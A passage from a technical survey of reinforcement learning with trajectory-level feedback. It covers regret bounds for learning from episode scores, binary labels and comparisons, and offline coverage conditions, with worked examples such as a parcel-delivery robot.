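The scores don't determine the four rewards. A, B, C and D could be worth 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0, or 0.2, −0.1, 1.0 and 0.5. The second list subtracts 0.5 from each first-step reward (A and B) and adds 0.5 to each second-step reward (C and D). Because every trajectory contains one action from each step, this changes neither the scores nor the best policy.

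With ten steps and two actions at each, there are 1,024 possible trajectories but only 20 rewards, one for each action at each step. Adding a constant to both rewards at one step and subtracting it from both at another leaves every trajectory's total unchanged. There are nine independent ways to do this, which leaves 11 unknowns, so 11 well-chosen exact scores determine the totals of all 1,024 trajectories.

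The same method works when actions lead to different states. The parcel robot has six possible deliveries and six rewards, and five of the scores determine the sixth. If the stairs always led to the front hall and the lift always to the back corridor, the scores couldn't show whether the lift or the corridor was responsible for a delivery's score. But no policy could then use one without the other, so the ambiguity wouldn't affect which policy is best.

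In general, let n(s, a) be the number of times a trajectory takes action a in state s. Then

score = Σ n(s, a)·r(s, a) + noise, summed over all state-action pairs.

The learner knows the counts and the score, so it can estimate the rewards by linear regression. Each score contains information about every step, so the learner doesn't need a separate experiment for each one. If it runs 1,000 of the ten-step episodes with random actions, and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1, it can estimate the difference in reward between the two actions at each step with a standard error of about 0.06.

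*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) estimates the rewards by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. It uses the visit counts from the actual trajectories rather than the average counts a policy would produce. Computing those averages would require the transition probabilities, so using the actual counts prevents errors in the estimated transitions from distorting the reward estimates.

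### Exploring when only the sum is known

The learner also has to decide which policy to try next. Suppose it has tried only AC, many times. It can estimate the sum of the rewards for A and C almost exactly, but not either reward separately. An algorithm that adds a bonus for the uncertainty in each reward would keep trying AC, even though more trials would add almost no information.

Efroni and colleagues' first algorithm therefore computes a single bonus for the whole policy. If the transitions are known, its regret over K episodes is of order SAH√K. But finding the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and bonus is computationally hard. Standard planning doesn't work here because it chooses the best action one step at a time, working backwards from the last step, and this bonus doesn't split into separate amounts for each step.

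Their second algorithm uses Thompson sampling. Before each episode, it adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as if the noisy rewards were exact. The noise has the same correlations as the estimation errors. A draw that raises A lowers C by almost the same amount, so the noisy value of AC hardly changes, while the values of AD and BC can change a lot. Each reward still belongs to a single step, so standard planning works. With unknown transitions, the regret is of order S²A^1.5·H^1.5·√K, provided S·A is at least H.

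The optimal rate with per-step rewards in this setting is H√(SAK). With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound for trajectory scores is about 1,400 times larger. It would still be about 450 times larger with one step (H = 1), where a trajectory score is the same as a per-step reward, so most of the gap must come from the algorithm or the proof rather than from the missing per-step feedback.

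*Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to large state spaces where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. A single noise draw gives the best policy a high enough estimated value only some of the time. The paper's algorithm, RE-LSVI, therefore makes several draws, plans for each and follows the plan with the highest estimated value. Each draw succeeds with probability at least 1/9, so 50 draws all fail less than 0.3% of the time.

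RE-LSVI has a regret bound of order √(d⁵H⁷K). A second algorithm, REPO, changes its policy gradually, as methods for training language models do, and its bound is H times larger. Here too, the bounds are loose at H = 1, where both give d^2.5·√K, while the optimal rate for a single choice with linear rewards is d√K.

### Averaging scores without estimating rewards

Regression assumes that rewards stay the same from one episode to the next. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, let an adversary change them before every episode. For each action in each state and step, their method estimates the U-function, which is the average score of a whole episode that includes that action there. It never estimates the reward of an individual step.

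Suppose the parcel robot takes the stairs and the lift equally often, so that two thirds of the times it reaches the front hall, it came by the stairs. Deliveries that end with ringing there average ⅔ × 1.2 + ⅓ × 1.6 = 1.33, and those that end with leaving the parcel average ⅔ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 1.0 = 0.73. The difference of 0.6 equals the difference between the rewards for ringing and for leaving the parcel. The first step adds the same 0.33 to both averages, because the choice in the hall can't affect how the robot got there. This holds only if the robot's choice in the hall doesn't depend on its route. If it rang only after taking the lift, the lift's reward would make ringing look better than it is.

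The algorithm estimates these averages from single episodes by dividing each score by the probability that the current policy would take the action at that point. It then makes actions with better averages more likely. A bonus favours actions that lead to parts of the environment the current policy rarely visits. Efroni and colleagues note that simple policy-gradient methods can also learn from whole scores, but the number of episodes they need may grow exponentially with H when exploration is difficult.

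If the transitions are known, Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm has regret of order H²√(SAK) when S·A is at least H². They prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With per-step rewards, the optimal rate is H√(SAK). Having only one score per episode therefore multiplies the regret by H, so reaching the same average regret takes H² times as many episodes, or 100 times as many when each episode has ten steps.

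### How much the missing breakdown costs

Du and colleagues seem to find the opposite when episodes are divided into m segments and each segment gets a numeric score. Their algorithm for known transitions, E-LinUCB, first runs episodes chosen to give information about every combination of rewards. Its regret is of order SA√(HK) for every m, a factor of √H lower than that of Efroni and colleagues' first algorithm. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound of √(SAHK) for every m, including per-step rewards.

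| Problem | Algorithm | One score per episode | Per-step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards, known transitions | E-LinUCB | SA√(HK) | at least √(SAHK) |
| Fixed rewards, unknown transitions | Thompson sampling (Efroni and colleagues) | S²A^1.5·H^1.5·√K | H√(SAK) |
| Changing rewards, known transitions | U-function | H²√(SAK) | H√(SAK) |
| Changing rewards, unknown transitions | U-function | H³S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) |

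*Order of the best regret bounds discussed here, ignoring logarithmic and lower-order terms. In the first two rows, rewards and transitions are the same at every step.*

The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how noise from different steps adds up. If the learner repeats one action in one state for ten steps, the total reward divided by ten is the average of the ten rewards, so seeing each reward separately would add nothing. Du and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that more segments give more observations but each contains less information about the total.

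Now suppose that each episode passes through ten different states in a fixed order, with several actions in each, and that each step's reward has independent noise with a variance of 1. With per-step feedback, the learner faces ten separate bandit problems, each with this noise. With one score per episode, the noise from all ten steps adds up to a variance of 10, so the learner needs about ten times as many episodes. This is consistent with the upper and lower bounds of Du and colleagues, which differ by a factor of √(SA) and so allow a dependence on m when there are many different states.

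The learner needs 100 times as many episodes if the rewards at all ten steps rise and fall together, because the total then varies ten times as much as a single reward and its variance is 100 times larger. Lancewicki and Mansour's lower bound uses problems in which an adversary can make the rewards do this. For numeric feedback with ten steps, not seeing each step's reward can thus multiply the number of episodes needed by 1, 10 or 100, but that number stays polynomial in H.

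When transitions are unknown, nobody has yet established exactly how much harder it is to learn from one score per episode than from per-step rewards. The U-function bound in the last row is H times the best bound for per-step rewards, and neither is known to be optimal. Upper bounds alone can easily overstate the difference. For 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the previous best bound for changing rewards and trajectory scores was 8 billion times larger than Lancewicki and Mansour's.

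### One bit per episode

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) replaces the score with a single label, success or failure. The probability of success is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the trajectory's features. The learner can estimate the weights by logistic regression, much as it estimates rewards from numeric scores by linear regression.

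Choosing a policy becomes harder because the learner must succeed as often as possible rather than maximize the sum inside the logistic curve. Suppose two routes lead to the same final state, one with a running total of −3 and the other with +3. In that state, the learner chooses between a safe action that adds 0 and a risky one that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability.

| Total before the last action | Success with safe action | Success with risky action |
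|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 14% |
| +3 | 95% | 86% |

The learner should take the risk if it is behind and play safe if it is ahead, even though the state is the same. The best policy may therefore depend on the whole history of the episode, and there are exponentially many histories.

Chatterji and colleagues' first algorithm has regret of order √N over N episodes, but they can't guarantee that it finds its next policy in a reasonable time. Their second algorithm has that guarantee if the features add up over the steps and the learner can reach every part of the feature space. Its regret grows like N^(2/3), partly because it keeps setting aside some episodes for exploration. Under these bounds, halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes with the first algorithm and eight times as many with the second.

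Du and colleagues avoid the problem because their learner, which also sees thumbs up or thumbs down, uses these labels only to estimate rewards and still tries to maximize the expected total reward. Both actions in the table add 0 on average, so the learner has no reason to remember its route. Planning is therefore hard in Chatterji and colleagues' setting because of the learner's goal, not because it gets only one bit per episode.

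Trajectory comparisons need only a small change to the regression. The learner subtracts the visit counts of one trajectory from those of the other and fits a logistic curve to the answers. Steps that both trajectories share cancel out. In the example with actions A to D, AC beats BC with probability 0.574, which gives a difference of 0.3 for the first step. AC beats AD with probability 0.622, which gives a difference of 0.5 for the second. These differences add up to 0.8, so AC should beat BD with probability 0.690. Constants cancel at every step, so ten steps with two actions leave 10 unknowns instead of 11.

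*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller and colleagues, 2020) uses a Bayesian version of this regression, but guarantees low regret only in the limit of many episodes. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives the bound described earlier for small tables. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) studies regret when the preference between two trajectories depends on linear features. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, the guarantee in *Dueling RL* assumes known transitions, and the algorithm has to search a large class of policies, so it's unclear how to run it in practice.

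Comparisons present the same obstacle as numeric scores, since the uncertainty about a comparison belongs to a pair of whole trajectories and doesn't split into bonuses for single steps. Wu and Sun also solve it by adding random noise to the estimated rewards. Pavlovic and colleagues believe that Wu and Sun's algorithm was the first computationally efficient one for learning from comparisons in linear problems. The computational difficulty therefore came from labelling whole trajectories, and the same method works for both scores and comparisons.

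Pavlovic and colleagues extend the approach to kernel models, in which rewards and transitions are smooth functions of the state and action. Their algorithm, PROSTO, runs two policies per round, sees one comparison and adds noise drawn from a Gaussian process, a random smooth function. Its regret over K rounds is of order K to the power

1 − (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1)),

where a larger β means a smoother kernel. At β = 2, regret grows like K^0.92, and halving the average regret takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. At β = 10, it grows like K^0.63, and about 7 times as many rounds are enough. With the √K regret of linear problems, it takes four times as many.

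The slow rate for rough kernels isn't evidence that comparisons slow learning. For the family of kernels they study, even algorithms with per-step numeric rewards only recently achieved average regret that goes to zero. The only such algorithm they know of may not run in polynomial time, whereas PROSTO does.

### Splitting an episode into labelled segments

The results so far come from different problems and algorithms, so they can't isolate the effect of replacing a numeric reward with a binary label. Du and colleagues keep the problem the same and change only the feedback. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, their regret bound contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m) from the first section. For these labels, their algorithm fits the rewards by logistic regression on the segments' visit counts, adds random noise and then plans as usual.

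Their lower bound uses a problem with two kinds of episode. The learner starts in one of several states, each with a single best action. The reward at every step is r_max if the learner takes that action and (1 − ε)·r_max if it takes any other. With H = 10, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two kinds of episode total 10 and 9. The table shows how many episodes of each kind the learner needs before the average labels are about two standard errors apart. For numeric labels, each step adds independent noise with variance 1.

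| Labels per episode | Episodes with numeric labels | Episodes with thumbs up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | about 81,000 |
| 2 | 40 | about 1,200 |
| 5 | 40 | about 190 |
| 10 | 40 | about 200 |

With one label per episode, the better episodes get a thumbs down about 5 times in 100,000 and the worse ones about 12 times, so the learner has to wait for these rare labels. With five labels, one for each segment, each segment's total is 2 or 1.8, where the logistic curve is much steeper. Using more than five labels doesn't help further here, because the segments' totals and the differences between them become small.

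For every c between 0 and ½, Du and colleagues prove that the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

exp((½ − c)·H·r_max / m)·√(SAmK),

once K is large enough. The exponent can come as close as desired to that of the upper bound, but a smaller c requires more episodes. With 100 state-action pairs, one label per episode and c = 0.1, the bound applies after about 9 million episodes and the exponential factor is 55. The other factors match less well, since the upper bound also contains S³A³H².

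Their simulations match the theory. They used 100 steps, r_max = 0.5 and up to 100 labels per episode. With thumbs, regret fell rapidly as the number of labels increased. With numeric sums, it hardly changed for small m and fell slightly for large m. However, the numeric experiment had only three states, so episodes visited the same states many times. A breakdown is least useful in this case, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an episode visits many different states.

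### Do comparisons have the same exponential cost?

A thumbs up is equivalent to winning a comparison against an imaginary episode with a total reward of 0. In a real comparison, the learner can choose an opponent with a similar total, which avoids the flat part of the curve. In the example above, about 19 comparisons, instead of 81,000 thumbs, would be enough to tell the two kinds of episode apart if the opponent were a recorded episode worth 10. Any recorded episode would work, since all totals are 9 or 10. The lower bound for thumbs therefore doesn't apply to comparisons.

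But in another problem, the learner again needs exponentially many comparisons. Suppose a safe action always leads to a total reward of 0, while a risky one leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability. The learner knows that the two outcomes are worth either +10 and −9 or +9 and −10. On average, the risky action is better than the safe one by 0.5 in the first case and worse by 0.5 in the second.

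Comparing the good outcome with the bad one doesn't help, because they differ by 19 in both cases. The learner has to compare one of them with the safe outcome, which differs from it by 9 or 10, depending on the case. Telling 9 from 10 takes about 81,000 answers, as many as with thumbs, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the outcomes. Choosing a different opponent can't prevent this, because there are only three kinds of trajectory.

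If the environment also contained nine outcomes evenly spaced between the safe and the good one, the learner could compare neighbouring outcomes and add up ten small differences, which would take about 2,000 answers. Avoiding an exponential number of answers therefore depends on finding trajectories with intermediate rewards. The guarantee for the moving-opponent method of Chen, Chen and colleagues covers only single responses, so it doesn't show whether this is possible.

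Dividing the episodes into segments would also help. If each outcome's reward were spread evenly over ten steps, the per-step differences would be 1 or 0.9, and about 2,000 per-step comparisons from some 200 pairs of episodes would be enough. Per-step feedback can therefore help far more with comparisons and thumbs-up/down labels than with numeric rewards.

### When the score is not a sum

All these methods assume that step values add up, either to the score itself or inside the logistic curve. If the value of the second action depends on the first, the score of BD can't be worked out from those of AC, AD and BC. With ten steps and two actions each, allowing every pair of steps to interact raises the number of unknowns from 11 to 56. If all steps can interact freely, there are 1,024 unknowns, one for each trajectory. Steps can interact in this way when an episode counts as a success only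 if every step succeeds.

Averaging whole scores is less reliable too. It still shows which action is better given how the current policy reaches a state, but the better action may change when the policy changes its earlier steps. In the example with running totals of −3 and +3, the risky action looks better while most episodes reach the state at −3. If the learner improves its first step and usually arrives at +3, the safe action becomes better. The learner would need to keep track of its running total, or whatever else in the history affects the final score.

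## Learning from a fixed dataset of labelled trajectories

In the methods described so far, the learner mostly decides which episodes to run next, but often it can't. A hospital has records of past treatments, a robotics company has logs of old deliveries, and developers of language models usually fit a reward model to comparisons they have already collected. Offline reinforcement learning means learning from such data without running new episodes. Its success depends on whether the dataset contains enough examples of what a good policy would do.

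### Coverage per step and per trajectory

Theorists describe this with coverage, a ratio between how often a target policy does something and how often the dataset contains it. The target is usually the best policy. There are two versions:

- **Per-step coverage** is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of the probability that the target policy takes that action in that state at that step, divided by the same probability in the data.
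- **Per-trajectory coverage** is the largest value, over all trajectories, of the trajectory's probability under the target policy divided by its probability in the data.

A larger ratio means worse coverage. If the data never contain something that the target policy does, the ratio is infinite.

Suppose a trajectory has H steps, each with a single state and two actions, A and B, and a fair coin toss chose every action in the dataset. The target policy always picks A. Per-step coverage is 2, the ratio of the target policy's probability of picking A (1) to the probability of A in the data (½). The all-A trajectory has probability 1 under the target policy but 1/2^H in the data.

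| Steps per episode | Per-step coverage | Per-trajectory coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 2 | about 1 billion |

With per-step rewards, good per-step coverage is generally enough. At each step, half of the recorded trajectories contain A, so the learner can estimate A's reward at that step from half of the data.

Learning from whole-trajectory labels does not always require the second kind of coverage, even though each label describes a complete trajectory. The regression in the previous section used the same kind of coin-toss data. With 1,000 random ten-step episodes, it estimated the difference between the two actions at each step to within about 0.06, although the best trajectory would appear in such a dataset only about once.

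### Pessimism with recorded comparisons

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a dataset of trajectory pairs, each with one answer from a judge. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps:

1. Find the reward function that makes the recorded answers most likely.
2. Keep every candidate reward function that makes them nearly as likely.
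3. For each policy, find the remaining reward function under which the policy has the smallest advantage over a fixed reference policy. Return the policy for which this worst case is best.

The third step is an example of pessimism. An offline learner can't run new episodes to find out whether an action is bad, so it should avoid actions that may look good only because the data contain few examples of them. A learner that can run new episodes should instead try actions whose value is uncertain.

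FREEHAND needs the reference policy because comparisons don't reveal a constant added to every trajectory's reward. Without a reference, a candidate reward function could make any policy look worse by lowering all rewards equally. If the reference is the policy that collected the data, the learned policy is also at least as good as that policy, with high probability. The third step is computationally hard in general, though Zhan and colleagues sketch a version that replaces the strict limit on candidates with a penalty.

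FREEHAND finds a policy within ε of the target from about C_r²·κ²·log N/ε² comparisons, where N measures the size of the reward class and κ is the constant for a flat link function. The coefficient C_r compares a reward function's error on the target policy with its error on the recorded pairs. C_r² is never larger than per-trajectory coverage if the reference comes from the data, and it can be much smaller. In the coin-toss example with ten steps, C_r² is at most 5 if a trajectory's reward is a sum of per-step rewards, but it can reach about 512 if the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory.

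### A dataset that hides which step deserves the credit

Zhan and colleagues then prove that good per-step coverage alone doesn't guarantee that C_r is small. Their hard problem needs only two steps, each with the same state and actions A and B. Half of the recorded trajectories are AB and the other half BA, so per-step coverage is 2 for any policy. Two reward functions are possible:

| | AB | BA | AA | BB |
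|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both functions give every recorded trajectory a total of 1, so every comparison is a fair coin toss and no amount of data can show which function is right. The best policy under each function has a value of 2. Any policy's values under the two functions add up to 2, so under at least one of them it falls short of the best by at least 1.

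Numeric scores for whole trajectories wouldn't help, because every recorded score would also be 1 on average. With exact per-step rewards, a single trajectory would be enough. The difficulty therefore comes from the lack of per-step feedback, not from comparisons.

From this result, Zhan and colleagues conclude that learning from trajectory feedback is intrinsically harder than learning from per-step feedback, and that the amount of data needed has to depend on per-trajectory coverage. They support the second claim with another lower bound, which says that the error after N comparisons is at least of order √(C/N) when N is large, where C is per-trajectory coverage. But their proof uses a problem in which all the actions in a trajectory are the same, so per-step coverage is also C, and the bound can't show that the larger of the two ratios determines the amount of data needed.

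### Why errors can't keep cancelling out

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that if per-step coverage is good, learning from trajectory scores is no harder than learning from per-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in H.

Both results assume that the score is a sum of per-step rewards, but they differ in where the data come from. Jia and colleagues assume that a Markov policy, whose choice depends only on the current state and step, collected the data. No such policy could produce the dataset of ABs and BAs. The state is the same after A as after B, so a Markov policy that sometimes picks each action at each step would also produce AA and BB, and their scores of 2 or 0 would reveal the true rewards.

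Their proof turns this observation into a general inequality, the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma. Let f(s, a) be the error of an estimated reward and f(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Then, apart from constants and logarithms,

E_target[f(τ)²] ≤ H³ · C · E_data[f(τ)²],

where C is per-step coverage. If an estimated reward function predicts total scores well on the recorded trajectories, it also predicts them reasonably well on the target policy's trajectories, even if none of those appear in the data.

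Errors on single steps could still be large if they cancelled out, and the proof has to show that this is harmless. Suppose many recorded trajectories pass through the same state at step 6. On half of them, the errors before that state add up to +1, and on the other half to −1. For the totals to be correct, the later errors would have to add up to −1 in the first group and +1 in the second. But with a Markov policy, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the trajectory got there, so the later errors can't compensate for the earlier ones and the totals would be visibly wrong.

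Therefore, if the totals are nearly right, the error accumulated before any frequently visited state must be nearly the same on every route to it. That error may be large, such as +3 on every route to the state and −3 after it, but then it cancels out for the target policy too. States where the accumulated error varies a lot must be rare in the data, and the target policy visits them at most C times as often. On the remaining states, the accumulated error is nearly fixed at every step, so it can't build up along a new combination of steps. The difference between the two policies therefore counts once at each step, instead of the ratios being multiplied over the whole trajectory.

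Xuanfei Ren and Tengyang Xie's *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* uses a sharper inequality from *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), which trains language models on one score per response. The inequality replaces H³·C with H·C, but it bounds the square of the average error instead of the average squared error. Estimating a policy's value depends on the average error.

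This factor is close to the actual increase in squared error in the coin-toss example. Suppose the estimate is too high by e for A and too low by e for B at each of ten steps. In the data, the errors partly cancel, and the average squared total is 10e². For the policy that always picks A, they add up to 10e, and the square is 100e², which is 10 times as large. The sharper inequality gives an upper bound of 20 on this increase, while the bound from per-trajectory coverage would be 1,024.

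The lemma lets Jia and colleagues reuse algorithms that expect per-step rewards. The learner fits a per-step reward function to the total scores in half of its data, uses it to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. This simple version requires the data to cover every policy the algorithm might return, because one fixed reward function has to be accurate for all of them. A pessimistic version requires the data to cover only the best policy.

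The Markov assumption can fail in ordinary situations. If a company pools logs from two robots, one that always does A then B and one that always does B then A, it gets the dataset from the impossibility result. The mixture is not Markov, even though each robot's policy is. Including the previous action in the state would make the mixture Markov again, but the data would then contain no example of picking A after A, so per-step coverage would be infinite and the lemma would give no guarantee.

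### How much one numeric label costs

Ren and Xie measure more precisely how much the lack of per-step rewards hurts learning, using an algorithm called OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic). The algorithm starts from a policy that picks all actions equally often, then repeats two steps.

In the evaluation step, OPAC chooses a per-step reward function and a critic, which estimates the combined value of each action and the rewards that follow it. It penalizes reward functions whose totals don't fit the recorded scores, and critics whose values differ from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Among the pairs that fit well, it favours the one that rates the current policy lowest relative to the recorded actions. In the improvement step, it makes actions with high critic values more likely. At the end, OPAC picks one of the policies it has produced at random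 and follows it for a whole episode.

For per-step rewards between 0 and 1 and scores between 0 and H, OPAC needs about H⁴·C/ε² trajectories, where C is the per-step coverage of the best policy. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in some problems where C is at most 2. They compare this with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for learning from per-step rewards. With ten steps and ε = 1, these lower bounds are 10,000 and 1,000 trajectories, ignoring constants.

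OPAC's bound matches the lower bound if we ignore the logarithm of the number of candidate reward and value functions. If either of two actions could be the better one at each of H steps, there would be 2^H candidate reward functions, and this logarithm would grow linearly with H.

The hard problems are chains like the coin-toss example, with one state and two actions at each step. The score only has to lie between 0 and H and be right on average, so it could always be either 0 or H. An example is a medical record that shows only whether a patient recovered, where the probability of recovery rises in proportion to the quality of the treatment.

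To choose between actions A and B at one step, the learner compares the average score of trajectories that took A at that step with the average score of those that took B. If scores are 0 or H, their standard deviation is about H/2, and with n trajectories the estimated difference has a standard error of about H/√n. If the true difference is also about this size, the learner will often pick the wrong action and can lose about H/√n at each step, or H²/√n over an episode of H steps. Reducing this loss to ε takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

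Repeating the calculation with less noisy labels, which Ren and Xie's paper doesn't do, shows where the four powers of H come from. Suppose each step's reward is 0 or 1 with independent noise and an average near ½, and the two actions' average rewards differ by 0.1. The table shows how many ten-step trajectories the learner needs for the difference at one step to reach two standard errors.

| Label | Standard deviation | Trajectories needed | Growth on this chain |
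|---|---|---|---|
| A reward after every step | 0.5 | 400 | H²/ε² |
| The sum of these ten rewards | 1.6 | 4,000 | H³/ε² |
| One label of 0 or 10 with the same average | 5 | 40,000 | H⁴/ε² |

As in the online case with independent noise, replacing ten rewards by their sum loses a factor of 10. Replacing the sum by a label of 0 or 10 loses another factor of 10. This second loss arises because the label is noisier than the sum, not because per-step feedback is missing, since the learner already had only one number per trajectory.

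Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one label. On their own chain, the table suggests that the total gap is H² and that one of these two factors of H comes from the amount of label noise their model allows. Learning from per-step rewards takes only about H²/ε² trajectories on this chain, so the known H³/ε² bound for per-step rewards must come from other problems, presumably ones with random transitions.

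### Comparisons instead of scores

To learn from comparisons, OPAC only needs a logistic loss on the judge's answers in place of the squared error on scores. Ren and Xie prove that this version's error is still of order H²·√(C/n), times constants that depend on the judge's link function.

These constants can be enormous. Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for recorded comparisons, with an error bound that contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the range of total rewards. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor, which is about 55 for V = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ for V = 10. So the rate in H is the same as for numeric scores only if the judge's link function doesn't become flatter over the relevant range as episodes get longer. Jia and colleagues consider the exponential factor a fundamental feature of the Bradley–Terry model. An online learner can sometimes avoid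 it by comparing trajectories of similar quality, but an offline learner can't because the pairs are already fixed.

But the fixed pairs may happen to be informative. In the ten-step chain with differences of 0.1, all trajectories have totals within 1 of each other, so every comparison falls on the steep part of the logistic curve. A regression on the judge's answers then needs about 3,200 comparisons to find the better action at one step with the same confidence as in the table. Labels of 0 or 10 are also single bits, but the same task takes 40,000 of them because they are very noisy, while the judge in this model compares the true totals. Ren and Xie prove their matching lower bound only for numeric labels, and this example shows that it doesn't automatically apply to comparisons.

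Zhan and colleagues consider a judge who compares single actions instead of whole trajectories. The judge sees two actions in the same state and compares how much reward each would lead to if the learner acted optimally afterwards. For the parcel robot at the entrance, the judge would compare 1.25 for the lift with 1.20 for the stairs, and prefer the lift 51% of the time. The flatness constant then depends only on how much a single choice can matter, which may be far less than the range of total rewards. The dataset only has to cover single states and actions well. If the best action always beats the others by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². However, the judge has to know how to act optimally, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

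### When every step has to succeed

The change-of-trajectory-measure lemma applies only when the trajectory's score is a sum over its steps. Ren and Xie show what can happen when it isn't, using the all-success objective, where a trajectory scores 1 only if every step succeeds. A mathematical proof is similar, since one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid.

The problem resembles a combination lock with one right action at each of H steps. If coin tosses chose the recorded actions, per-step coverage is 2, but only one trajectory in 2^H opens the lock. Every other trajectory scores 0, whether one of its steps was wrong or all of them were. Ren and Xie prove that for any learner with n trajectories, some problem of this kind leads to an expected shortfall of at least

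¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

To bring the shortfall below 1/8, the learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 256 for ten steps and about 270 million for thirty. With per-step labels, a single trajectory is enough, because each label shows whether the action taken was right, and if it was wrong, the other one is right.

Ren and Xie use a coefficient to measure how badly a scoring rule hides the rewards of individual steps. It is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward functions' step-by-step difference to the difference in their final scores. For the ten-step lock, the coefficient is at least 5,120. They prove that a general version of OPAC needs only polynomially many trajectories if this coefficient and a similar one for planning are moderate and the scoring rule meets some technical conditions.

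The lock takes exponentially many trajectories to learn because recorded trajectories almost never succeed. Suppose instead that a wrong action still succeeds nine times in ten. Then about 21% of random thirty-step trajectories succeed completely, and the learner needs about 5,300 labels to find the better action at one step with the usual two standard errors. With the lock, it would need about a billion trajectories on average to see one success. A dataset from a policy that already succeeds fairly often can therefore make the all-success objective much easier to learn.

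### Larger gaps for reasoning chains

The results above may not apply to language models that solve problems step by step, an important case of learning from final outcomes. Jia and colleagues point out that if each word piece is an action, the state contains all the text written so far. The last state then identifies the whole trajectory, so per-step coverage is no better than per-trajectory coverage. If the target policy makes each word piece of a 100-piece answer 10% more likely than the data policy does, it makes the whole answer 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times more likely.

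*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) claims that learning from final outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from step labels, both for reasoning and for factory production. In its model, the outcome depends only on the final state, and each stage shrinks the difference between good and bad earlier steps by a constant factor η. The number of outcomes needed to evaluate a step therefore grows exponentially with its distance from the end. With 10,000 final inspection results, a factory can evaluate only about the last 47 stages if η = 0.85, or about the last 72 if η = 0.90.

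Emadi notes that this result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because coverage grows exponentially with the horizon in his setting. The blurring assumption also limits the result's practical significance. With 10,000 outcomes, a learner can detect differences in the success rate of about one or two percentage points. If a step is too far from the end to evaluate, it therefore changes the success rate by less than that under the policy that collected the data. Many such steps could still matter together, or one could matter more once the later steps improve.

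Strong blurring also fits poorly with Emadi's other assumption, that a chain succeeds only if all its steps are correct, because the final state must then preserve every earlier mistake. In his example of 100 steps that are each correct 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 37% of the time. A mistake at the first step lowers this to zero, and a drop that large is easy to see in the outcomes.

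The gap in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) is much smaller. For chains of n steps that meet a non-redundancy condition, the thesis claims that learning to check a chain takes about n/ln n times as many samples with final outcomes as with step labels. This predicts a ratio of 6.7 for 20 steps, and the thesis reports measuring the same ratio. It describes the measurement as compatible with the polynomial gap of Jia and colleagues. A measurement at a single length can't show how the ratio grows with n. The derivation divides a lower bound for outcomes by an upper bound for step labels, so it shows only that the gap is at least this large.

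## Exploration with general function classes: an exponential gap

A learner that runs its own episodes can collect data that a fixed dataset lacks, but it has to find the relevant parts of the environment itself. The online guarantees for trajectory scores described so far relied on a small number of states or on linear rewards. Chen and colleagues drop both restrictions and prove that trajectory scores are enough whenever the environment is small in a certain sense. They also construct problems that are easy with per-step rewards but exponentially hard with trajectory scores.

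### Coverability

In the previous section, coverage compared a target policy's visits with those in a given dataset. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a property of the environment by asking how good the coverage could be if someone who knew the environment chose the data. The coverability coefficient is

C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a).

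Here d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h is any distribution over the state-action pairs at that step. A small C_cov means a single set of distributions covers every policy the learner considers.

Xie and colleagues show a simpler way to calculate the same number. It uses the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state-action pair. C_cov is the largest sum of these probabilities within a single step. At the parcel robot's second step, some policy is certain to ring in the front hall and another is certain to leave the parcel there, while no policy reaches the corridor more than half the time. The sum is 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3. At the first step it is 2, so C_cov is 3. In the ideal dataset, each front-hall action would make up a third of the second-step data and each corridor action a sixth.

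Coverability is never larger than the number of state-action pairs, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the robot sees a camera image instead of the name of the place. There may be millions of possible images, but C_cov is still 3, because the robot can influence which place it reaches but not which image of that place it sees. This holds even if people walk through the picture, as long as the robot's actions don't affect them.

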